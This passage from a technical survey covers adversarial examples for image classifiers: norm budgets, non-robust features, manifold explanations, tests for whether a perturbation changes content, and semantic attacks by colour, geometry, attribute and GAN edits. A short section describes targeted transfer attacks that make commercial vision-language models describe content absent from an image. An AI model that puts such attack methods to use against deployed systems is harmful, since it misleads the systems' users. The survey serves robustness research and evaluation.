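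These experiments used six to ten broad classes, whereas ImageNet evaluations normally use all 1,000 labels, many of which differ only in details such as the pattern of an animal's coat. A perturbation that leaves a dog recognisable as a dog might well hide the features that identify its breed. People who know the breeds would have to check this, because the experiments with broad classes don't test it.

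Attacks on robust models need more caution. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the original label seems to be wrong for several images in every hundred, mainly among those that decide the score. This matters little when comparing models that score 74% and 50%, but a great deal when someone claims a one-point improvement. Transfer attacks at 16/255 deserve the same check if the surrogate is adversarially trained, because the L2 length of their perturbations on a 224×224 image can come fairly close to 30, the length at which Gaziv's participants mostly saw a different animal.

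On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, an attacker can sometimes change the label people give an image. Robust accuracy at this budget still measures how stable the model's answers are, but a high score doesn't show that the model agrees with people. The same applies to L0 budgets of 25 pixels or more. If an evaluator uses budgets this large, people should label the attacked images, and the score should use their labels. Images they disagree on are best reported separately, because neither the original label nor the model's answer is clearly correct.

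## Finding out whether the perturbation has changed the content

An attack can change an image's content without changing its original label. For example, a red car repainted blue is still a car. But perturbations computed on an ordinary network at the usual budgets almost never change the content. These budgets are too small for most visible edits, and the gradients lead the attack towards faint patterns that the network has learned to use but people ignore.

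### Addition rules nothing out

Adding a perturbation δ to an image x can change its content, because x + δ can describe any altered image. For example, if δ is a photograph of a wolf minus a photograph of a husky of the same size, adding δ to the husky photograph gives exactly the wolf photograph. The common explanation that additive attacks can't change a picture's content because they only add noise is therefore wrong.

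*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) comes close to this mistake when it contrasts "nonlinear generative transformations" with "linear, additive techniques". Its attack uses a generative model to make changes such as adding eyeglasses to a face. But subtracting the original face from the result gives a δ like any other. The two kinds of attack differ in how they search. The generative attack adjusts a few settings that represent nameable attributes, while an additive-noise attack adjusts every pixel value separately and keeps the total change small.

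### What an edit costs in pixels

Suppose a 224×224 photograph contains a vertical edge from top to bottom, with black on one side and white on the other. Moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes one column of 224 pixels, or 672 values, by the full range. The change has an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of √672, or 25.9. That is more than the largest L2 norm possible under an L-infinity limit of 16/255, although few people would notice the shift.

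Recolouring an object produces an even larger L2 norm. If the object fills a tenth of the image and each of its colour channels shifts by 0.3, about 15,053 values change, and the L2 norm is √(15,053 × 0.09), or 36.8. The L-infinity norm is 0.3, nearly ten times the budget of 8/255.

| Change to a 224×224 colour image | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move a full-height black-white edge by one pixel | 1 | 25.9 |
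| Shift every channel by 0.3 over a tenth of the image | 0.3 | 36.8 |
| Turn a black 2×2 spot white | 1 | 3.5 |
| Brighten the whole image by 8 grey levels | 0.031 | 12.2 |
| Largest change allowed at L-infinity 4/255 | 0.016 | 6.1 |
| Largest change allowed at L-infinity 16/255 | 0.063 | 24.3 |

An L-infinity budget mainly limits contrast. At 8/255, the attacker can slightly lower the contrast of a black-white edge but can't move the edge. Faint content, however, can be erased. If a thin cloud is at most 16 levels brighter than the sky, the attacker can remove it by darkening the cloud by up to 8 levels and brightening the sky by up to 8. The same budget also allows the attacker to write a faint word on a blank wall. A careful viewer could probably read the word, since Sen's participants noticed a plain square on a photograph at a median of 6 levels.

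An L2 budget instead allows strong contrast in a small area. Adding a white 2×2 spot changes an image by an L2 distance of only 3.5, and the change Tramèr and colleagues made when they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple had an L2 distance of 19. Someone checking for changed content should therefore look at low-contrast regions after an L-infinity attack and at small details after an L2 attack.

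### How far apart the classes are

Another way to judge a budget is to compare it with the distance between real images of different classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance from every test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances for each dataset and the budget they considered typical. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet.

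| Dataset | Budget | Smallest distance to another class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 | 7 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 | 3.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 | 45 |

On CIFAR-10, every test image differs from every training image of another class by at least 56 grey levels in at least one pixel value. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 levels therefore can't turn a test image into a training image of another class, because at least one value will still differ by 48 levels or more.

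Yang and colleagues use gaps between classes to prove that robustness and accuracy need not conflict. Their classifier measures a new image's distance to every class and picks the closest. If any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a perturbation smaller than r leaves the image less than r from its own class and more than r from all the others, so the classification stays correct. This method requires every image each class could contain, but in practice only the training set is available.

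A perturbation smaller than the gaps can still change the content. The gaps are only an upper limit on the smallest change that makes people relabel an image, because a picture can look like another class without matching any picture in the dataset. On MNIST, the smallest gap is 0.812, but Tramèr and colleagues changed people's labels by adding faint grey strokes, a perturbation of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the images that Bartoldson's panel found invalid were within 8/255 of the originals, a seventh of the smallest gap.

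L-infinity distance also easily makes classes look well separated, since two images are 56 levels apart if a single value differs by that much. It is a poor measure of resemblance. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to other images of its own class.

### Non-robust features

The budget still permits an enormous number of faint patterns, and the gradient determines which ones the attack uses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that the patterns it selects predict the label in the training data, even though people can't see them.

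They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this agreement survives the worst permitted perturbation:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test. Suppose every cat photograph in a dataset contained a checkerboard one grey level strong, and every dog photograph contained the same pattern with light and dark reversed. A network could separate the classes perfectly by measuring the checkerboard. An attacker could reverse the pattern by changing each pixel value by two levels, and nobody would see a difference in the animal.

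To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on deliberately mislabelled images:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original training set.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always taking the next class in the list.
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the classifier output the target class.
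4. Label the perturbed image with the target class, so that a picture of a cat might now have the label "dog".
5. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

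The last row is the most informative. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible content would call every ordinary cat a dog and score close to zero, while guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the perturbations, which contained information about the target class that a new network could learn and apply to real photographs.

This may also explain why perturbations transfer between models, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar non-robust features. A perturbation can therefore fool many networks without containing anything a person would recognise.

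### Objections to the feature account

The perturbations might contain faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a linear classifier that could use only ten features known to resist small perturbations. The classifier reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the random-target images, so visible cues could explain a fair part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result.) It reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, when trained on the fixed-rule images, so the result under the fixed rule stands.

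Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain no such features. He searched for perturbations that fooled one CIFAR-10 network while ten others of the same design kept giving the correct label. At 8/255, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD perturbations fooled the newly trained one 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his perturbations, the new network learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, and its accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% with PGD.

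Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for the link between features and transfer, because the perturbations that didn't transfer contained nothing another network could learn.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how common the two kinds are. They compared the outputs of four separately trained networks on the original and perturbed images, and divided the difference by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the other networks' outputs barely changed, so the perturbation exploited a quirk of the attacked network. The table gives the share of successful perturbations on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10.

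| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on the ordinary network used features that the other networks shared. Features peculiar to the attacked network matter mainly at very small budgets, or when that network is robust. The method assumes that networks trained from different starting points learn much the same features. Crawford and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for some network designs and datasets.

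A more basic objection is that a pattern may help a classifier without telling it much about the picture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built CIFAR-10 images containing only non-robust features and used them to train networks by four methods. One method used labels, and the other three learned without them by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They then scored how well each network's internal features supported classification, relative to a network trained by the same method on normal images. The relative score was as low as 0.307 for non-robust features but never below 0.791 for robust ones. They describe non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of training.

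Ilyas and colleagues also built a "robust" training set by changing images until they produced the same internal features as a target image in an adversarially trained network. They reported that ordinary training on this set gave a fairly robust classifier, but Li and colleagues found little robustness under AutoAttack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

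These objections concern whether the patterns should count as features of the data. They don't make the perturbations more visible, and both sides describe the patterns as meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a middle position, in which non-robust features respond to small patterns that usually occur together with larger, recognisable ones. For example, a network might learn a fine texture because it tends to appear on fur, and an attacker could then add the texture without the fur.

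### Leaving the data manifold

A second account is geometric. Most arrays of pixel values look like static, and realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible arrays. Researchers often picture that part as a curved surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values. Moving along the surface changes properties such as pose, shape or stroke width, while moving off it produces an image that a camera or pen would not normally make.

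Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on images whose manifold they knew exactly. They generated the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, varying their position, size, slant and rotation. They attacked a classifier with PGD and searched for the point on the manifold closest to each attacked letter. The closest point was almost always the original letter, so the perturbations had moved the images off the manifold at nearly a right angle.

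Random noise would also be nearly at right angles to the surface. If the surface has six dimensions and the image has 784 values, on average only 6/784 of a random perturbation's squared length, or 0.8%, lies along the surface. The experiment therefore shows that the attack didn't change the letter's shape, but not that it was designed to avoid changing it.

Stutz and colleagues also kept the attack on an approximate manifold by changing the latent code of a generative model. This produced edits a person could describe, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. These edits were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually needed a larger change in pixels, so a norm budget favours perturbations that leave the manifold.

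A perturbation can contain both a faint change to the content and noise that affects the network. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) split PGD perturbations into the part along an approximate manifold and the part at right angles to it. In one example, the attack changed a network's answer from 8 to 2. The part along the manifold was small, but amplifying it showed the loops of the 8 starting to open. In another example, from plane to ship, this part coloured the grass blue like the sea. In the paper's examples, this recognisable part barely changed the network's scores, while the noisy part at right angles to the manifold came close to changing the label by itself. So a faint shape in a perturbation may not be what fools the network.

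The true manifold of photographs is unknown, and results depend on how researchers approximate it. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that on real datasets, attacks along its approximate manifold succeeded more often than attacks off it, even against adversarially trained models. An attack therefore doesn't need to leave the manifold to fool a network. *GeoDetect* (2026) finds that attacked images leave the manifold in CLIP's embedding space, but this doesn't show what happened to the pixels.

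### Four tests of a perturbation

An evaluator can run a few quick tests for changed content before paying for a panel. Each test uses the saved images, so that δ includes any rounding.

The first check is to amplify the perturbation and look at it. Displaying 0.5 + δ/(2ε) makes unchanged values mid-grey, values lowered by the full budget black and values raised by the full budget white. With ε = 8/255, this increases contrast about 16 times. Fine static over the whole image suggests that the content is unchanged. The outline of the original object often appears too, because the network is more sensitive there, but it adds nothing new to the picture. If there seems to be a new object, people who don't know the target class should describe what they see in this perturbation and in several computed for other images. They should then look at x + δ at normal contrast, because a shape that is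 obvious at 16 times the contrast may be invisible in the image itself.

The evaluator quantifies this impression by taking the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each channel of δ and computing the share of its power (squared magnitude) at low frequencies. For a 224×224 image, independent random noise has about 1.6% of its power at or below 16 cycles across the image. A perturbation with 30% of its power in that range contains broad patches or gradients and deserves a closer look.

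The power spectrum can't identify content. Brightening the whole image puts all the power at zero frequency without adding any object. Moving the vertical edge by one pixel produces a thin line, which has only about 15% of its power at or below 16 cycles. Shapes also depend on how the waves line up (their phases), which the power spectrum doesn't measure. A useful control keeps the power at each frequency and randomises the phases. If viewers see a dog in δ but not in the scrambled version, the dog is not simply a product of coarse noise.

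A third test is to add δ to a plain grey image and classify the result. The attacked network's label is nearly useless. In a linear model, δ shifts the score by w·δ on any background, so the target label would appear whether or not δ looked like anything. A separately trained network is only slightly better, since it may use the same invisible features, as the relabelling experiment showed. An adversarially trained network is more informative because it relies less on those features, and people are the best judges. If nobody can recognise anything in δ, even when it is amplified, it probably hasn't added an object, although it could still have removed one or changed a colour.

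The last test is to change the image without altering its visible content and see whether the network still gives the wrong answer. JPEG compression discards much of the fine detail in each 8×8 block, and a denoiser removes patterns that are unusual in photographs. Diffusion-based defences denoise the image by adding random noise and then removing it step by step. *NAPPure* (2025) explains that these defences assume an attacked image has left the manifold of natural images and try to return it there.

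If the original label returns after mild compression or denoising, the wrong answer probably depended on fine noise, because neither would normally remove a pineapple painted into the image. If the wrong label survives, that is much weaker evidence that the content has changed. Crawford and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images at 16/255, then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Ordinary PGD perturbations kept the attack's target label 95.1% of the time, although they came from an ordinary network and used non-robust features. For perturbations built not to transfer, the target label survived 3.9% of the time and the original label returned in 85.7% of cases. The test can therefore distinguish quirks of one network from features that networks share, but not shared features from visible content.

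The strength of the denoiser also matters. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) warns that adding too much noise to a clean image can destroy its meaning, so the paper's method sets the amount for each image using a diffusion model's estimate of how far the image lies from typical ones. An evaluator should at least process the unaltered image with the same settings, and discard the test if that image's label also changes.

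### Robust models and recognisable gradients

Perturbations made using adversarially trained networks are the main exception to pixel-level noise. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues reported that these networks have gradients that look meaningful to people. When they used the gradients to perturb images with a large budget, the images took on features of the target class. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used such gradients to generate pictures, fill in missing regions and turn rough sketches into realistic images. These perturbations are also additive, so an additive perturbation can change an image's content.

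Ilyas and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model in which two classes are normally distributed, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best ordinary classifier has a gradient along Σ⁻¹μ, which gives more weight to directions in which the data varies little. Adversarial training in effect increases the variances and makes them more alike, so the gradient turns towards the line between the two means.

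Suppose μ = (1, 0.2), with a variance of 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. The ordinary gradient is then (1, 20), at 76 degrees to the line between the centres. Following it mostly changes the second value and hardly moves a point towards the other class. With the strength parameter in the formula set to 1, adversarial training raises the variances to about 2.6 and 1.1. The gradient becomes (0.38, 0.18), only 14 degrees from the line. Following this gradient makes a point look more like a typical member of the other class.

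The dimpled manifold account explains the same effect differently. In this account, adversarial training moves the boundary between classes further away in directions off the manifold but leaves the distance along the manifold about the same, so the recognisable part of the gradient becomes relatively larger.

Whether the shapes appear in a normal test depends on the budget. For CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs an average L-infinity change of 0.013, or about 3 grey levels, to alter the features that an ordinary network shares with others trained like it. For an adversarially trained network, the average is 0.051, or 13 levels. The usual budget is only 8 levels, but the required change varies between images with a standard deviation of 6 levels, so 8 is enough for a sizeable minority of them. This may explain the deceptive images that Bartoldson's panel found.

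### Transfer attacks on vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and answer questions about it. Attackers usually can't inspect the commercial ones, so they rely on transfer from open models. In a targeted attack, they try to make the commercial model describe something that isn't in the original picture.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 report that, at 16/255, perturbations from the more successful of these attacks contain recognisable parts of the target. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) found that perturbations that failed on commercial models tended to be spread evenly and lack clear detail, while its own contained details of the target and transferred much more often. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* had found a related result for image classifiers, where perturbations from robust networks transferred better than those from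 ordinary networks and were closer to what people recognise.

These reports weaken the usual assumption that a 16/255 perturbation is meaningless noise, but they don't show that people see the target in the altered image. A shape that is clear in the amplified perturbation may be lost at normal contrast among the photograph's own edges and textures. A model's description of the image isn't evidence that people see the target either, since the attack was designed to fool the model.

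A label test with a fixed list of classes could easily miss a change such as a faint dog in the sky of a street scene, because viewers might still correctly answer "street". Asking them to describe everything they see is better. If viewers mention the dog when they describe the attacked image but not the unaltered one, the perturbation has changed the content, and a model that also mentions the dog is at least partly right.

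## Making semantic changes by editing colour, geometry and attributes

An attacker who wants to repaint a car can search over colours directly, instead of over pixels. The attacker chooses an edit T that people would recognise, such as a rotation, and looks for the setting θ that does the most damage:

maximise L(x′, y) over θ, where x′ = T(x; θ)

The attacker limits θ, for example to angles below 30°, but not the norm of the pixel change. The pixel change can therefore far exceed any usual budget, as it did for the repainted object in the previous section. The picture can still look plausible because the search only considers recoloured or rotated versions of the original.

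Fewer parameters also make the search easier. An additive attack on a CIFAR-10 image sets 3,072 values, so it usually needs a gradient. A rotation combined with a shift has only three parameters, so an attacker with query-only access can try hundreds of combinations. Some of the edits below have far more parameters and behave more like pixel attacks.

| Edit | What the attacker chooses | Safeguard for the label |
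|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 2 numbers | One colour channel stays fixed |
| Rotation and shift | 3 numbers | Limits on angle and distance |
| Warp | 2 numbers per pixel | Penalty on uneven movement |
| Recolouring by a network | Colour hints and their positions | Lightness stays fixed |
| Texture transfer | Every pixel value | Few steps, similar source image |
| Attribute edit | A few numbers, or a whole feature map | Generator trained to change only the attribute |
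| New image from a GAN | A latent code | Generator conditioned on the label |

No safeguard in the right-hand column is a guarantee, and each fails in its own way.

### Shifting hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, describe each pixel by its hue (a position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue levels). Their attack adds one number to every hue and another to every saturation:

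hue′ = (hue + δ_H) mod 1, saturation′ = clip(saturation + δ_S), value′ = value

Adding 1/3 to the hue turns pure red into pure green. The attacker shifts all pixels by the same amount, because separate random shifts would cover the image with coloured speckle. The attacker tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts, starting with saturation shifts near zero and widening the range, and stops when the model first misclassifies the image.

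On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a VGG16 network fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly on every attempt, so the low figure doesn't mean that the network misreads most recoloured pictures. The first attempt, a random hue shift, fooled it on just over 14% of images. Because the attack has only two parameters, it also gives little control over which wrong answer the network produces. Targeted attacks succeeded 35.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, but only 1.2% when Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) tried the method on ImageNet in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*.

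Hosseini and Poovendran argue that changing an image's colours doesn't change its label, because people name objects by shape rather than colour and leaving the value channel unchanged preserves the shape. They support this with sample images rather than by testing whether people still give the images the same labels. The argument fails for classes that differ mainly in colour. A lemon shifted towards orange may be hard to tell from an orange, and ImageNet has a class for each.

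Keeping the value channel fixed doesn't always preserve shape either. Pure red and white both have a value of 1, because each has at least one of red, green and blue at full strength. If a picture shows a red letter on a white page, lowering the saturation by 1 turns the letter white and it disappears, although no pixel's value has changed.

### Rotating and shifting

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its width and height, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

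u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu, v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

They compared three ways of choosing the angle and the two shifts. The first follows the gradient for 200 steps. The second tries ten random settings and keeps the one the model handles worst. The third tries every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, 775 in total.

| Search | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
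|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 2.8% | 31.4% |

For rotations, ten random guesses lowered accuracy far more than 200 gradient steps. The loss for rotations has many poor local maxima where gradient search gets stuck, unlike the loss under a pixel norm. An evaluator who reused PGD for rotations could report 62.7% accuracy for a network whose worst-case accuracy is 2.8%. Grid search is the better choice for any edit with two or three parameters, and it doesn't need gradients.

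The errors do not seem to come mainly from the black corners and lost edges of the rotated images. Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cropped, and trained new networks on such images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 91.8% to 6.6%.

A 30° tilt is obvious to any viewer, so limiting the angle preserves the label rather than fidelity. The largest angle that preserves the label depends on the classes. An upside-down dog is still a dog, but a 6 rotated by 180° becomes a 9. Engstrom and colleagues chose their limits to keep the images visually similar and did not measure at what point people's labels change.

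### Warping

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) moves each pixel separately. The altered image takes its colour at (u, v) from a nearby point in the original, (u + Δu, v + Δv), and blends the four surrounding pixels if that point falls between them. This edit has a meaning as a change in geometry, but the attacker must still choose two values per pixel, Δu and Δv, which is two-thirds as many parameters as in an additive attack on a colour image.

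The safeguard is a penalty on neighbouring pixels that move differently. For neighbours p and q it is

√( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² )

summed over all such pairs. The attack minimises a Carlini-Wagner loss plus 0.05 times this sum. Moving the whole picture by the same amount costs nothing, while tearing an outline apart costs a lot. In practice, most of the movement occurs along the edges of the main object.

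Xiao and colleagues' targeted warps succeeded against two undefended CIFAR-10 networks 99.6% and 98.8% of the time. A simple defence, averaging each 3×3 block of pixels, raised accuracy on the warped images to only 45% and 50%. When the researchers included the averaging step in the attack, it succeeded nearly every time.

The penalty discourages distortion but sets no upper limit on it. Bending the ends of a 3 smoothly inwards until they almost touch the middle gives something close to an 8, and an attacker will accept the penalty for this if less distortion doesn't fool the classifier. Xiao and colleagues asked viewers which image looked more realistic, a test that a well-drawn 8 would pass.

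### Recolouring and texture transfer

Bhattad and colleagues recolour a photograph with a colourisation network, which adds natural colours to black-and-white pictures. The network receives the lightness of every pixel and a few hints that give the true colour at chosen points. The attack uses gradients to adjust the hints and their positions until the classifier outputs the target class.

The attack keeps the lightness channel fixed, which follows perceived brightness much better than the value channel does. The red letter on a white page would remain visible, because red is darker than white. The network has also learned which colours are usual for which surfaces. The attack sorts the pixels into eight colour groups, measures how certain the network's colour predictions are for each group, and places 50 true-colour hints in the most certain groups, so a road tends to stay grey while an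 umbrella can become any colour.

With hints from four groups, the attack reached its target on an ordinary ResNet-50 99.8% of the time. The safeguard that keeps colours natural depends on leaving the colourisation network unchanged. When the attack could change the network's weights, it painted a grey road blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it a tench, a kind of fish. The car was still plainly visible, so the correct label was unchanged, but the colours were no longer natural. Like the hue shift, recolouring can change the correct label where colour defines the class.

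The same paper's texture attack changes the pixels directly rather than through a small set of parameters. It measures which features of a VGG-19 network occur at the same places in a source image, then alters the victim image to match those statistics while lowering the classifier's loss for the target class. The source is the target-class image most similar to the victim image. The attack stops after 14 steps, or after three rounds of 14, because longer runs can make a photograph look like a painting.

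This attack has a particular problem with labels, because hyena was one of the classes and spots copied from a hyena are real evidence of a hyena. If the copied texture is strong enough, an answer of "hyena" may be partly right.

### Editing attributes of a face

Joshi and colleagues use generators that redraw a face with a chosen attribute made stronger or weaker. The attacker passes the gradient of a Carlini-Wagner loss back through the classifier and the generator to the attribute settings. They tested the attack on 500 photographs of celebrities, against a gender classifier that was 99.7% accurate on such photographs.

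| Attributes the attack could change | Accuracy, gradient search | Accuracy, worst of 10 random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Five attributes, different generator | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| Six attributes, different generator | 39.4% | 40.4% |

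Attacks that could edit more attributes were generally stronger. Adding an attribute can't weaken the best possible attack, since the attacker can leave it unchanged, but a real search may not find that attack. With five attributes, ten random edits beat the gradient search by 38 points, probably because the gradient search got stuck, as it did with rotations.

To study the number of dimensions on its own, Joshi and colleagues replaced the generator with a simple additive edit, x′ = x + UUᵀδ, where the k columns of U are the directions in which the image may move. On synthetic 10×10 images, accuracy fell as k rose. They also proved a bound for a linear classifier on two normally distributed classes with standard deviation σ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the error rate β satisfies

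β ≤ exp( −(m − kcε)² / 2σ² ), provided m ≥ kcε

Here m measures how well the classifier separates the class centres, and c depends on how the permitted directions align with the classifier. If m = 3, σ = 1 and cε = 0.2, and c doesn't change with k, the bound is 2% for one direction and 61% for ten. A loose bound doesn't prove that an attack exists, so this result mainly explains why a few harmless directions are easy to resist.

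Joshi and colleagues also report that their edits lowered accuracy more than PGD, which left it at 26.2%. The comparison used an L-infinity budget of 1.74, which is larger than any change possible with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the values ran from −1 to 1, as they do in many generators, the budget was 87% of the full range. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0% at this budget, so the PGD result seems to reflect a weak attack rather than an advantage of attribute edits.

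The generator is supposed to change only the chosen attribute. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that attributes are hard to separate, and in this test some of them are relevant to the answer itself. For example, one of the second generator's five attributes is a moustache, and if the attack adds one to a woman's face, people may also answer "man".

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, attack face verification, where software decides whether two photographs show the same person. They chose 17 attributes that should not affect identity, mainly expressions and hair colours. A generator produces a second version of the face with one attribute changed, and the attack mixes the two versions:

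x′ = decoder( β ⊙ features of the original + (1 − β) ⊙ features of the edited face )

Qiu and colleagues set the strength of the edit with a separate β between 0 and 1 for every location and channel in the features, rather than a single number, and penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring locations. They found the separate values critical to fooling the software while keeping the image quality high. They report 67.7% success against a commercial verification service without querying it beforehand.

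In the flexible version, an attack described as "blonde hair" can alter details all over the face, so its success doesn't show that the software misidentifies people when they dye their hair. To support that claim, an evaluator should test the version controlled by one number.

### Drawing new images from a GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns a list of random numbers (the latent code) into an image, against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, use a generator g(z, y) that takes both a latent code z and a label y. They keep y fixed and search for a z that minimises three terms:

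- −log f(t | g(z, y)), which is low when the attacked classifier f gives the target label t
- λ₁ times the average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0), which keeps z near a random starting code z⁰, so that different searches give different images
- λ₂ times −log c(y | g(z, y)), which is low when a second classifier c still gives the intended label

The resulting image has no original, so fidelity doesn't apply to it. There is also no source photograph to supply a label, so Song and colleagues asked five workers to label each image or say that it fitted no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the workers' majority vote matched the correct label 99.6% of the time.

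Song and colleagues used an untargeted version of their attack to produce 1,000 images of each digit against each of two defended networks. Every image fooled its network by design, so the success rate is the share of images that people labelled as the intended digit.

| Intended digit | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| 7 | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 48.3% | 57.3% |
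| All digits | 86.6% | 88.8% |

The second network had a proof that L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1 could succeed on at most 5.8% of images. The proof covers only images close to real digits in the dataset, so the 88.8% doesn't contradict it. But about half of the images meant to be a 1 failed the label test, perhaps because a single stroke can vary only a little before it becomes another digit or a meaningless mark.

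The second classifier can't prevent this, because the search can find images that fool it too. *AT-GAN* (2019) also notes that the classifier's agreement doesn't ensure a realistic image, so the method needs human evaluation.

Later methods try harder to keep the label unchanged. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, train a model to separate features that all classes share, such as stroke thickness, from those that define the class, and change only the shared ones. In their example, altering the thickness of a 7 makes a classifier read it as a 1. Li, Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Transcending Adversarial Perturbations*, reserve part of the latent code for the label and train that part on the correct labels. Both methods depend on how well the model separates the two kinds of feature, so the images still need a label test.

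Training a GAN on varied photographs is difficult, and Bhattad and colleagues noted in 2019 that GAN-based attacks had been limited to simple datasets. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) searches the latent codes of StyleGAN2, a much better generator. However, StyleGAN models usually cover only one kind of subject, such as faces or vehicles.

### How models trained against noise cope

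Training against small L-infinity perturbations gave almost no protection against colour shifts or rotations. The next table gives accuracy before and after each attack.

| Edit | Ordinary network | L-infinity-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% → 5.7% | 87.3% → 8.4% |
| Rotation and shift, CIFAR-10 | 92.6% → 2.8% | 80.2% → 6.0% |
| Rotation and shift, MNIST | 99.3% → 26.0% | 98.7% → 1.2% |

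On MNIST, the robust network did much worse than the ordinary one, mostly because of shifts. With shifts alone, the ordinary network kept 89.8% accuracy and the robust one 34.1%, while the two were about equal under rotations alone.

Robust training helped more against warps. PGD training reduced their success rates on the two CIFAR-10 networks from nearly 100% to 49.2% and 31.6%. The protection was still weaker than against noise, as the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rates were only 21.4% and 13.9%. The paper calls these tests white-box, but its description could also mean that the warps were computed on the undefended networks, in which case the true white-box success rates would probably be higher.

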